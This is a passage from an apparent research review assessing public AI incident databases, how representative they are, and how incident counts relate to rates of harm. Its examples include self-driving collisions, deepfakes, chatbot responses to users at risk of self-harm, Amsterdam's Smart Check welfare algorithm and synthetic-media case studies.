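Recurring incidents of this kind can reveal a fairly specific gap in guidance. The girls in Almendralejo had not used the app, so parental controls on their phones could not have protected them. Guidance that relies on such controls misses these cases, however rare or common they are. Jiao and colleagues go further and argue that no control aimed at the user could have helped. That seems too strong, because the users were also school students, and an effective age check might have stopped them. Jiao and colleagues would prefer the tools to verify that the person depicted has consented. That would address the harm more directly, but we can't tell from these incidents whether it would work, because none involved a tool that checked consent properly.

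Researchers who claim that something recurs also need to check that they are counting separate events. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,705 entries from the same three public collections without first removing duplicates between them, so an event that appears in all three could be counted three times.

A count of zero can also mislead. Jiao and colleagues' coders never used the category "anxiety / distress", though at least one of the 1,331 incidents very likely made a child anxious. The coders could assign only one individual harm to each incident, and the codebook had a similar category called "emotional distress". Other harms are missing because of how the databases define an incident. Li and colleagues point out that a gradual loss of critical thinking, for example, involves no single event to report.

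### Who responds after harm?

Incident records can also help researchers study what happens after an incident. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the AI Incident Database in *From Incidents to Insights*. They recorded who built each system, who deployed it and who was harmed, then read the reports on the 48 incidents that the database's editors had tagged with at least one response.

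Richards and colleagues conclude that being able to identify who is responsible for an incident does not necessarily lead to better accountability. Incidents in which the same organisation had built and deployed the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with responses. Incidents in which both the developer and the deployer were unknown, most of them deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of the incidents with responses.

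The first comparison rests on small numbers. If chance had decided which 48 incidents received a response, about 22 would have involved a single organisation. The actual number was about 16, and chance could plausibly produce a gap of that size. Chance is much less likely to produce the second gap, which was about 14 incidents against an expected four or five. But the responses in those cases came from victims, parents, schools and legislators rather than from those responsible. After the Westfield case, parents organised meetings, a student founded a charity and lobbied in Washington, and New Jersey committed to drafting a law.

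The tag was supposed to mark official statements by developers or deployers, but editors had also applied it to other people's reactions. Only 5 of the 163 tagged reports met the original definition. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. The official responses promised improvement without explaining what the companies had learned, so being identifiable isn't enough to make a company give a useful public account of a failure. We can't conclude from these data that identifiable companies are less accountable than anonymous ones, because the tag mostly measures how much other people reacted.

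Richards and colleagues are cautious about guidance. They suggest that companies' responses are more substantive when a regulator has jurisdiction or when the victim is another organisation. For cases where a company harmed users of its own system, the first suggestion is based on seven incidents with responses. In three of these, the authorities used existing law to hold the company to account. The second suggestion is based largely on two Microsoft cases, in which the company wrote a blog post after harming users but opened a formal inquiry after harming an organisation. Both suggestions need proper testing before they can support a rule.

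Using a broader definition of "response", Popchanovska and colleagues had a language model look for reported responses and found them in 71% of entries, compared with 5% of incidents in Richards and colleagues' data. The model counted actions by courts, regulators and others, as well as apologies and denials. Popchanovska and colleagues warn that they did not check whether anyone had carried out the reported actions or whether the actions reduced harm. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the most frequent responses as recommendations.

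### Searching for harm to workers

All these studies depend on researchers finding the relevant incidents. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) tested whether someone making policy on work could do this. The AI Incident Database, which then held 721 incidents, had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched the text of its news reports for seven terms, such as "hiring" and "workplace". The searches returned about 126 incidents. Ledford read the matching reports and judged that 57 incidents involved harm or risk to workers from AI in the workplace.

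None of the seven search terms worked well alone. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were relevant, but they were only about a tenth of the 57 relevant incidents found. "Workplace" matched the most relevant incidents, 22, but also 15 irrelevant ones. "Compensation" matched 33 incidents, of which only 11 were relevant, because the word also appears in stories about payments to consumers. The 57 may be incomplete, since the search would have missed any incident whose reports used none of the seven terms.

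The OECD's monitor has a "workers" label, which returned 600 American incidents from January 2023 to August 2024. But the label covers both people whose work AI replaces and people under pressure to build AI systems. The monitor also classed 35% of these incidents as future threats.

Ledford concludes that the two trackers are not detailed or reliable enough to support comprehensive policy on protecting workers, and calls for better definitions. The evidence for the first point is strong, because it concerns the databases themselves and anyone can repeat the searches. It is harder to settle which definitions to adopt. For example, Ledford excluded errors in unemployment benefits as outside the workplace, but a labour ministry might well want to include them.

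New labels would also have to record what the existing ones leave out. When an eating disorder helpline replaced human staff with a chatbot, the harm taxonomy's field for the AI's task could record "chatbot" but not the emotional work the staff had done. Someone searching that field for jobs lost to AI would not find the case.

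## How representative are incident records, and can counts become rates of harm?

Ledford's searches could only find workers whose cases had already reached a database. Richards and colleagues warn that incident collections typically reflect how people report incidents more than how often things go wrong. Anyone who uses these collections as evidence for guidance therefore needs to know which harms they miss and whether incident counts can show anything about how dangerous a system is.

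### How a harm gets into a database

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters a harm must pass through before it appears in a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. In one example, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country marks applicants down for living in certain postcodes.

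A harm enters an incident database only if somebody first detects it. A person who is refused a loan knows about the refusal, but can't see that the bank also refused most of the neighbours. Somebody must then attribute the harm to an AI system, which is difficult if the bank's letter doesn't mention one. Somebody must also keep a record, and it must reach a person who will report it. The report must then reach the database, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. In the example, no applicant can afford to sue and no journalist writes about the model. The bank eventually replaces it, and nobody identifies the pattern.

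The losses compound from one filter to the next. If each of the six filters let through half of the harms that reached it, only one harm in 64 would reach the database.

Researchers have rarely measured how many harms pass a given filter, but there are some figures for disclosure. Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, suggesting that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, an American complaints organisation. Companies seem no more forthcoming. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to companies' mandatory filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and found that the companies had reported only 33 (1.7%) themselves. SEC filings are meant to inform investors, so a company may leave out an incident that would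 not matter to shareholders.

Company filings also have some of the same gaps as news coverage. They mentioned the relevant type of risk before or soon after the event for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Adding filings to the databases would do little to reveal harms for which no specific person can sue.

Which incidents get recorded depends on a small number of people. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that four named individuals had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of May 2024. Two years later, the database had received 4,932 submissions from 123 named contributors and another 934 from anonymous ones. Most contributors who corresponded with the database submit an incident when they happen to read about one, though some use keyword alerts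 or search actively. One prolific contributor told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for more reports on an incident when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. The number of reports attached to an incident is therefore a poor measure of how much attention it received.

Incident records are most likely to include harms that are sudden, dramatic and obviously caused by AI, and whose victims speak English and have the means to complain. Examples are a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States and a fatal crash that a regulator investigates. Other harms are detectable but less likely to become public. A biased algorithm may come to light only because somebody sues, and a government may keep a terrorism case secret for reasons of national security.

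Slow harms are the least likely to appear in incident records. Jiao and colleagues give the examples of a child becoming dependent on a chatbot and of subtle persuasion. They also point out that none of their 1,331 incidents includes a child's own account. Every account came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform.

### Whose incidents do the databases contain?

The United States accounted for 46.9% of the 905 incidents in AIAAIC's repository in May 2024, the United Kingdom for 6.5% and China for 5.9%. Agarwal and Nene also counted the AI Incident Database's reports by source. *The Guardian* published the most, with 143, followed by *The Verge* and *The New York Times*, and all eight most frequent sources were British or American outlets.

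Some of this skew is probably real, since American companies built many of the systems and Americans were early users of them. AIAAIC's country field mixes where an incident originated with where it had its main effect, so 46.9% is not the American share of victims. But India, with more than a billion people, very likely had more incidents worth recording than the 21 that were recorded.

The skew towards large companies is just as hard to interpret. Allmendinger and colleagues combined the three main databases and merged duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents that could be matched to SEC filings. Their matched incidents make up only about 16% of the whole collection, since most incidents involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI was not in the matched set because it did not file with the SEC, but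 it was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. All these companies have huge numbers of users and attract a lot of press coverage, so their high incident counts may not mean that their systems are unusually dangerous.

Databases can also overcount incidents. The OECD's monitor groups news articles within a rolling four-day window, so it may treat a follow-up story published a week later as a new event. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the trend.

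News coverage and incident databases can also reinforce each other. In 2026, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog said that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a "study" (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). Such coverage may well prompt people to look for and submit more cases.

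### Why a count is not a rate

Three quantities determine how many incidents a database records:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting propensity

Exposure could be measured in conversations or miles driven, which makes the harm rate the number of harms per conversation or per mile. Reporting propensity is the share of harms that pass all the filters and get recorded. A small invented example shows how exposure, the harm rate and reporting propensity can move in different directions.

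| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 million | 4 million | × 4 |
| Harms per million conversations | 100 | 50 | × 0.5 |
| Harms that occurred | 100 | 200 | × 2 |
| Share of harms recorded | 5% | 10% | × 2 |
| Recorded incidents | 5 | 20 | × 4 |

A headline about this chatbot would say that incidents had quadrupled. In fact the total harm doubled, and each conversation became half as risky.

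Dividing by exposure is not enough to correct the mistake. The database has five recorded incidents per million conversations in both years, so the chatbot would appear as risky as before. The analyst also needs to know that reporting doubled.

If the reporting propensity stays the same from one year to the next, it cancels out when an analyst compares the two, even if its value is unknown. This is a good reason to study trends rather than levels, and Mengesha and colleagues rely on it. But a stable reporting propensity is a strong assumption for AI, because attention can change quickly. Allmendinger and colleagues note that 12% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk in their annual reports in 2023, and 72% did in 2025. This increase doesn't show that AI became six times as risky, and journalists and volunteers may have changed how they report incidents just as fast.

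### Checking the news against compulsory reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare a news-based record with a better one. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and to report each year how many miles its cars drove autonomously. Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports with the 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from July 2014 to February 2025.

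The comparison covers January 2019 to February 2025. Abraham and colleagues call this 85 months, but those dates span only 74, so either the dates or the count must be wrong. The AI Incident Database had between zero and four incidents a month, while California had as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 means they rose and fell in perfect proportion and 0 means no linear relationship. Late news coverage doesn't explain the mismatch, because the highest correlation at any delay of up to six months was 0.199, at two months, and it was not statistically significant.

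Abraham and colleagues also assigned each month to one of six phases modelled on the stages of an epidemic. The phases include "no evidenced occurrence", "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated", and the assignment depends on how high the count is and whether it is rising. The two records put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa turns this into a measure of agreement beyond chance:

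(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Kappa uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, so a value this close to 0 means the news-based record was almost useless for working out which phase California's collisions were in.

These figures make the database look somewhat worse than it is. It had no incidents in 54% of the months, while California had at least one collision every month, so the two could have agreed in at most 46% of months. With so few incidents, the database would also have tracked the collisions only loosely even if journalists had chosen at random which collisions to report.

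The two records also count different events. California's contains collisions, many of them minor, involving companies testing self-driving cars in the state. The AI Incident Database's 75 incidents come from several jurisdictions and include near misses and software anomalies. One concerns the navigation app Waze during a wildfire, and another, allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Even perfect news coverage would not make the two lists match. A fairer test would check whether each Californian collision appears in the database. Most would probably be missing, since California's record has 793 collisions, more than ten times the database's total.

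News-based incident counts can even rise when actual incidents fall. Cruise suspended its robotaxis after one of them dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and its reported collisions in California fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Over the next six months, self-driving incidents in the news-based AI Incident Database rose because media coverage surged, although the rise was not statistically significant. Someone who judged the suspension by the database could conclude that it had made self-driving cars less safe.

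Abraham and colleagues used California's mileage data to turn incident counts into a rate. From December 2020 to November 2024, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in the state, and the AI Incident Database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The count stayed roughly flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. They take this to suggest that growing use, rather than growing risk, drives the number of incidents.

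That may be right, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If there had been no trend, chance would have produced a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. The result doesn't show that the rate stayed level either. A fall of 0.023 a month would add up to about 1.1 over the four years, which is large compared with an average of 1.67, but 39 incidents are too few to tell whether the rate fell. The calculation also divides incidents from several jurisdictions by miles driven only in California.

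Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models can't determine the phase on their own and that experts should interpret them. To illustrate, they read the incident reports and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. This is a sensible way to use the database, but it doesn't test expert judgment, because they already knew the industry's history. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so changes in the number of incidents come mainly from changes in miles driven. Because the analysis starts from that assumption, its result can't be used as evidence that the cars are no more dangerous.

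### Deepfakes and the effects of policy

Deepfakes have no equivalent of California's collision reports, so Abraham and colleagues had to find substitutes. They estimated exposure from the stars that users of GitHub, a site for sharing software, had given to eight projects for making deepfakes or cloning voices. A star is a kind of bookmark, and its weight in the estimate halved every 24 months. They estimated media attention from Google searches for "deepfake". They then used a regression to predict monthly incidents from exposure, media attention and a trend over time, and treated any excess over the prediction as a sign of higher risk.

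The AI Incident Database had 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The raw count surged in 2023, but the adjusted measure of risk had already jumped in March 2022, and it stayed high on average for the remaining 43 months. Abraham and colleagues found a similar jump when they varied their main assumptions, so it is probably a real feature of the data. Its date is less certain, because in one check it moved to September 2021. They link the jump to the release of face-swapping tools such as Roop, but elsewhere they credit Roop with a sharp rise in deepfakes in 2023, which would be too late to explain a jump in 2022.

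The substitutes are a bigger problem. A star shows that somebody bookmarked a project, not that anyone made a deepfake with it, and the students in Almendralejo used a commercial app. From February to September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any period, yet the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average because the number of stars had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the risk had really returned to normal or stars had just grown faster than incidents. The regression also includes a trend, so if deepfakes became steadily more harmful, it would treat much of the increase as expected rather than as extra risk.

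The current phase assigned to deepfakes depends on the scheme. Under the six-phase scheme used for cars, deepfakes have been "endemic and mitigated" since March 2022. Under a simpler scheme that Abraham and colleagues prefer, they are "endemic and unmitigated". A regulator would want to know which is true, but the incident data don't settle it.

Abraham and colleagues then estimated the effects of 22 laws, company policies and other initiatives by comparing the adjusted risk in the three months before and after each one. These are four of their results, with p-values corrected for the number of comparisons:

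| Event | Change in adjusted risk, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's contest to build deepfake detectors, December 2019 | +1.77 | 0.006 |
| TikTok's policy update, August 2020 | −1.78 | 0.002 |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, November 2023 | +0.44 | 0.288 |
| EU AI Act enters into force, August 2024 | +0.29 | 0.068 |

They also grouped the events into four waves. Risk rose significantly around the first two waves, in 2020 and 2022, and didn't change significantly around the other two. They concluded that early action by platforms reduced risk, and that broad frameworks failed because such frameworks can't reach anonymous users.

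The estimates are too fragile to support that conclusion. The database averaged only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month around 2020, so the six months surrounding TikTok's update would typically contain one or two incidents worldwide across all platforms. The same method also implies that Facebook's contest made matters worse by almost exactly as much as TikTok's policy improved them. A contest to detect deepfakes seems unlikely to have done that, and if the result is a coincidence, there is equal reason to doubt the TikTok result. The null result for the AI Act isn't informative either, because the Act's first prohibitions took effect six months after it entered into force. Abraham and colleagues do caution that their comparisons are descriptive, since other things were changing at the same time.

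### Are chatbots getting safer for people at risk of self-harm?

Mengesha and colleagues instead estimate exposure and harm separately, using whatever public data they can find. They start with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as harm and over what period. In their main example, they look at conversations in which American users seek support about suicide or self-harm, and ask in how many the chatbot encourages it or fails to discourage it. They compare 2024 with 2025.

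They first estimated how many Americans use any chatbot in a given week, based on ChatGPT's published user numbers, its share of web traffic and the share of its users who are American. Their estimate rises from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then multiplied the weekly figures by 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). Adding up the weekly results gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

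To estimate harm, they assumed that chatbots gave an undesired response in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They derived these percentages from OpenAI's published tests of successive models.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
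| Harmful responses per relevant conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

So the harm rate fell by almost half while the total harm rose by two thirds. Mengesha and colleagues misprint the last ratio as "3/1.7 = 0.55". It should be 1.7/3, which supports their conclusion that the rate fell.

The calculation assumes the harm rate rather than measuring it. It multiplies conversations by the percentage of undesired responses to get the number of harmful responses, so dividing that number by conversations just returns the percentage, averaged over the year. The percentage is assumed to be 60% for the first 19 months, so the whole improvement comes from the last five months of 2025, which rely on OpenAI's figures.

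OpenAI warns against using those figures in this way. It chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it says the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The true share of harmful responses is therefore probably well below 60%, and the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably much too high. OpenAI also counts any response that does not fully comply with its guidelines as an error, which is a broader category than responses that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it.

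There is better evidence for the direction of the change, at least for ChatGPT. In OpenAI's main test of conversations about suicide and self-harm, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 fell short in 9% of responses, down from 23% for the August version, a reduction of about 61%. OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in real conversations. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two further tests, in which failures fell by 47% for users who expressed an intention to harm themselves and by 44% for those who wanted instructions. All four measures come from OpenAI itself, but each shows an improvement with the October update.

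The size of the improvement over the whole period is much less certain. Mengesha and colleagues' drop from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction, but when clinicians compared the October model directly with GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, they found only 52% fewer undesired answers. Suppose this was the only improvement and it arrived in October. On Mengesha and colleagues' assumptions about user growth, a little over a third of 2025's conversations came after that date, so the year's rate would have fallen by about a fifth and the total harm would still have more than doubled.

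The estimate also applies OpenAI's results to every other company's chatbot. ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so the estimate relied more on this assumption at the same time as the improvement appeared. Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026. Character AI, where people talk to invented personas, had 45 million monthly users in 2025. Such services are popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the best-known suicide cases, and the personas tend to agree with users rather than challenge them. Mengesha and colleagues recognise this weakness and suggest analysing teenagers and character platforms separately.

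Incident records contribute almost nothing to the estimate. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database and found two matching cases in 2024 and twelve in 2025. The model estimated that between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations lay behind the twelve cases, largely because one entry was about OpenAI's own statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. They treat the database's figures as a minimum that points in the same direction as their main estimate. But one of those figures comes partly from the same company announcement as the main estimate, so the agreement is weak support.

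### Four trajectories, and when to abstain

Mengesha and colleagues classify each harm by whether exposure and the harm rate are rising or falling, and suggest a response to each combination.

| | Harm rate rising | Harm rate falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating: respond urgently | Mitigating: keep monitoring closely |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating: protect those still exposed | Receding: continue the current strategy |

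Their estimates put chatbots and self-harm in the "mitigating" category, where the rate of harm falls but total harm can still grow, as it did here. They say this category suggests that existing safeguards are working. That is one possible explanation, but the rate can also fall because new users face less risk than the early ones did.

To reflect uncertainty, they gave each of the four estimates a range, judging that each harm figure could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure figure by 1.5. A computer then drew many random values, mostly within those ranges, and classified each draw. With these inputs, the harm rate falls in roughly 82% of draws and rises in about 13%. Because disagreement among the draws is a sign that the direction is uncertain, the method then reduces both shares and moves the difference to "unclassifiable". The final probabilities are 58.6%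 for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

The decimal places are misleading because the ranges are rough judgments. The computer also drew the harm and exposure figures independently, even though Mengesha and colleagues had calculated one from the other. If they overestimated the number of users by the same proportion in both years, the harm and exposure figures would both be too high, but the rate would not change. The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI's test results hold for real conversations and for other companies, and nobody knows whether a factor of two is enough to cover that.

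The same method is more convincing for self-driving cars, because companies must report crashes to NHTSA, although the mileage is still an estimate. NHTSA's data contain 537 relevant incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. They put the probability of "mitigating" at 91%. The 2025 mileage depends on Waymo's share of the industry, which they took as the average of two figures, 49% and 68%. Using either figure alone would give a rate of roughly 4.4 or 7.5, both below the 2024 rate.

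For some harms, the evidence is too weak to support an answer. Mengesha and colleagues abstain when public data can't support even a rough estimate and experts either disagree or give a range whose highest plausible value is more than a hundred times the lowest. They also abstain when they can't reliably tell which of the two trends is growing faster. Their separate rule for database searches is to report no trend if either period has fewer than three full matches. The self-harm search found only two for 2024, so under that rule the AI Incident Database should not have counted as evidence of an increase.

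They decline to draw a conclusion in three of their other examples, two of which involve deliberate attacks. Attackers don't disclose how often they try, and failed attempts usually go unreported, so exposure is almost impossible to know. For cyberattacks on large financial firms, it's unclear even whether harm is rising or falling. In data from the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Different organisations contribute to Verizon's data each year, which could explain the fall. For investment scams that use deepfakes, harm and exposure both seem to be rising, but it isn't clear which is rising faster.

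The third example is wrongful arrest after a facial-recognition error in the United States. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, has documented two such cases a year from 2022 to 2024. That could mean the error is very rare, or that few victims learn that facial recognition led the police to them. To tell the difference, an analyst would need to know how often the police use the technology. Seven federal agencies ran a total of about 60,000 searches up to April 2023, but state and local police run most searches, and nobody systematically counts theirs.

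## What do deployment case studies add that incident reports leave out?

An organisation that documents its own AI system can count every use. When Amsterdam tested an algorithm on welfare applications in 2023, it recorded nearly 1,600 uses, including those that caused no problems. Nobody keeps such a count for most facial recognition searches by American police.

A deployment case study can also cover what incident reports usually leave out: failures caught in time, the cost of a safeguard, how staff behaved, and why managers decided as they did. Sidhu and colleagues point out that high-risk industries with mature safety systems routinely collect near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. They also want organisations to record who approved what and how concerns were escalated, so that investigators can later tell whether a governance decision contributed to a failure.

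Most case studies try to explain what caused an outcome, and researchers have two common ways to test such explanations. In process tracing, they check each step of the explanation against documents and testimony, and ask whether a rival explanation would have left the same evidence. Minutes from the meeting where officials made a decision, for example, are usually better evidence of their reasons than an interview a year later. Researchers can also compare matched cases, which are organisations that are alike in most relevant ways but made different choices or had different results. Organisations never match exactly, so these comparisons are better at suggesting causes than at confirming them.

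### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, caseworkers decide which welfare applications to pass to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit homes unannounced. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing an algorithm, Smart Check, to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations.

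The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. It chose a type of model that lets staff see how each factor affects the score. It used 15 factors, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The city also consulted widely. Its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved, but the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. The council persuaded the city to drop some variables, then called in March 2022 for an end to the experiment, which it considered disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Open Research Amsterdam, a website that describes the city's projects, credits the council with "valuable input", a phrase that on its own would suggest the council supported the experiment.

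Before using the model on real cases, the city tested it on recent applications. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that later analysed the model, gives these figures for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
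| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on three measures and against Dutch applicants on the fourth. No adjustment could have equalised all four. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data warranted investigation. Even if the model had wrongly flagged the same share of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged a larger share of the non-Dutch applicants who did not warrant investigation than of their Dutch counterparts, because they made up a smaller part of their group.

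The city therefore had to choose a measure, and it chose the share of all applicants wrongly flagged because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The model wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western nationalities at almost twice the rate of those with Western ones. The city retrained the model, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whom investigators had found worth investigating and more weight to Western ones, and doing the reverse for applicants whom they had cleared. This nearly closed the gap but widened another, between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't looked for.

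In the live pilot, the gap returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also increased the number of investigations but barely improved the share that found a problem. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city had hoped to save €2.4 million a year. It estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

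The evidence is not equally strong that the city removed the bias, that real conditions brought it back, and that the city stopped for that reason. There is good evidence that the early tests failed to predict the pilot's results, since Lighthouse Reports' analysis largely agrees with the city's internal reports. Privacy law prevented the newsroom from seeing individual records, so the city ran the newsroom's tests and sent back totals. The city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier data, but it probably didn't invent the numbers, because they are embarrassing to it.

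The reason the bias reversed is much less clear. Chance may have played a part. If the model had wrongly flagged 100 of 800 men and 122 of 800 women, to use invented figures, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 11% of the time. If it had made twice as many mistakes in each group, the figure would be about 1%. Before the algorithm was introduced, caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals, so the cause may lie partly in who applied or how investigators judged them, rather than in the model.

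The rise in investigations is easier to explain, because more than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A model trained on such data will tend to flag too many people, and Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed this.

Even the claim that Smart Check did no better than caseworkers needs checking, because sources differ on how people reviewed the applications. Pulitzer Center's article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports' account of its methods says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, leaving no parallel review to compare it with. *Researchworthiness*, the entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes an employee checking applications after the model had labelled them, so that check wasn't independent of the model.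 If there was no parallel review, the comparison is between different applicants at different times.

The reasons for stopping are better documented. Groot Wassink told the city council a few months later that he would have found it hard to justify continuing after a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the team couldn't rule out discrimination but wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. The same results could have supported stopping or continuing. The deciding factor seems to have been that someone would have had to defend the pilot in public.

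The case shows that an explainable model, a bias test and wide consultation do not guarantee that a welfare algorithm will be fair. It also supports guidance that calls for a limited live trial before full use, with someone able and willing to end it. It doesn't show that every welfare algorithm would fail.

Rotterdam, another Dutch city that used an algorithm to look for welfare fraud, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Outside investigators found the bias, and the city suspended the system. Amsterdam, by contrast, found its own problem within months. Testing probably helped Amsterdam discover the unfairness sooner, though it may not have made the algorithm fair. Ending the pilot did not make the process fair either, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found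 biased.

### The synthetic media cases

Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together companies, media organisations and civil society groups. In February 2023 it launched *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, voluntary guidance on realistic images, video and audio made or altered with AI. The guidance covers the builders of tools, the creators who use them, and the distributors who publish the results. Partnership on AI required all 18 of its supporters to write a case study on how they had applied the guidance, and added one of its own. It does not audit its supporters.

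*From Principles to Practices* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2024) describes two public broadcasters that considered using AI to hide the identity of people in a story and reached different decisions. The BBC used it to swap the faces of people in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous. A narrator announced this at the start, and a caption appeared with each altered face. Canada's CBC decided against using AI to hide a source's identity. It thought audiences were not yet familiar enough with synthetic media, which the BBC did not consider a problem, and it was unhappy that the software's supplier took so little responsibility for moderating content.

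Nobody would have reason to record either decision in an incident database. Together, the cases show that two organisations could support the same guidance yet reach opposite conclusions, and they show which judgment the organisations differed on. They don't settle who was right, because the country, story and software were all different. Leibowicz and Cardona also compare only the broadcasters' reasoning and don't measure whether viewers understood the captions or anybody recognised a source.

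The cases also contain advice that suits the organisation giving it. TikTok and the dating app Bumble have to identify synthetic media that their users upload. Both wrote that it would help if toolmakers built signals of origin into their products, and Leibowicz and Cardona adopted this as a best practice. The two companies are well placed to know what would help them, but the work they recommended would fall to other companies.

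In 2024 Leibowicz and Cardona listed six changes that would inform future versions of the guidance. One was advice on consent when the person depicted is dead or missing. The consent advice drew on cases such as D-ID, a video company that digitally recreated victims of domestic violence and let their families help write the scripts. Another change was a clearer threshold for when content is synthetic enough to need a label. Partnership on AI had promised to revise the guidance every year, but in August 2026 the published text included neither change.

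Both ideas appear instead in the recommendations of *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2025). It advises creators to consult relatives or estates, and asks the industry to agree on which edits are significant enough to disclose. It also recommends telling people where content came from and how it was made, rather than just labeling whether AI was involved.

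The later cases help explain that last recommendation. In Partnership on AI's *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure*, Google argues that a yes-or-no label can make it harder for people to judge whether content is trustworthy. When Partnership on AI (2024) announced an earlier round of cases, it also highlighted "label fatigue" among audiences and the difficulty of distinguishing AI-edited from AI-generated content. The companies' experience could plausibly have informed the new advice. But the cases didn't establish that contextual labels work better across platforms, and Leibowicz and Cardona themselves call for tests of how users respond to different kinds of disclosure.

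### Who notices when a cloud service fails?

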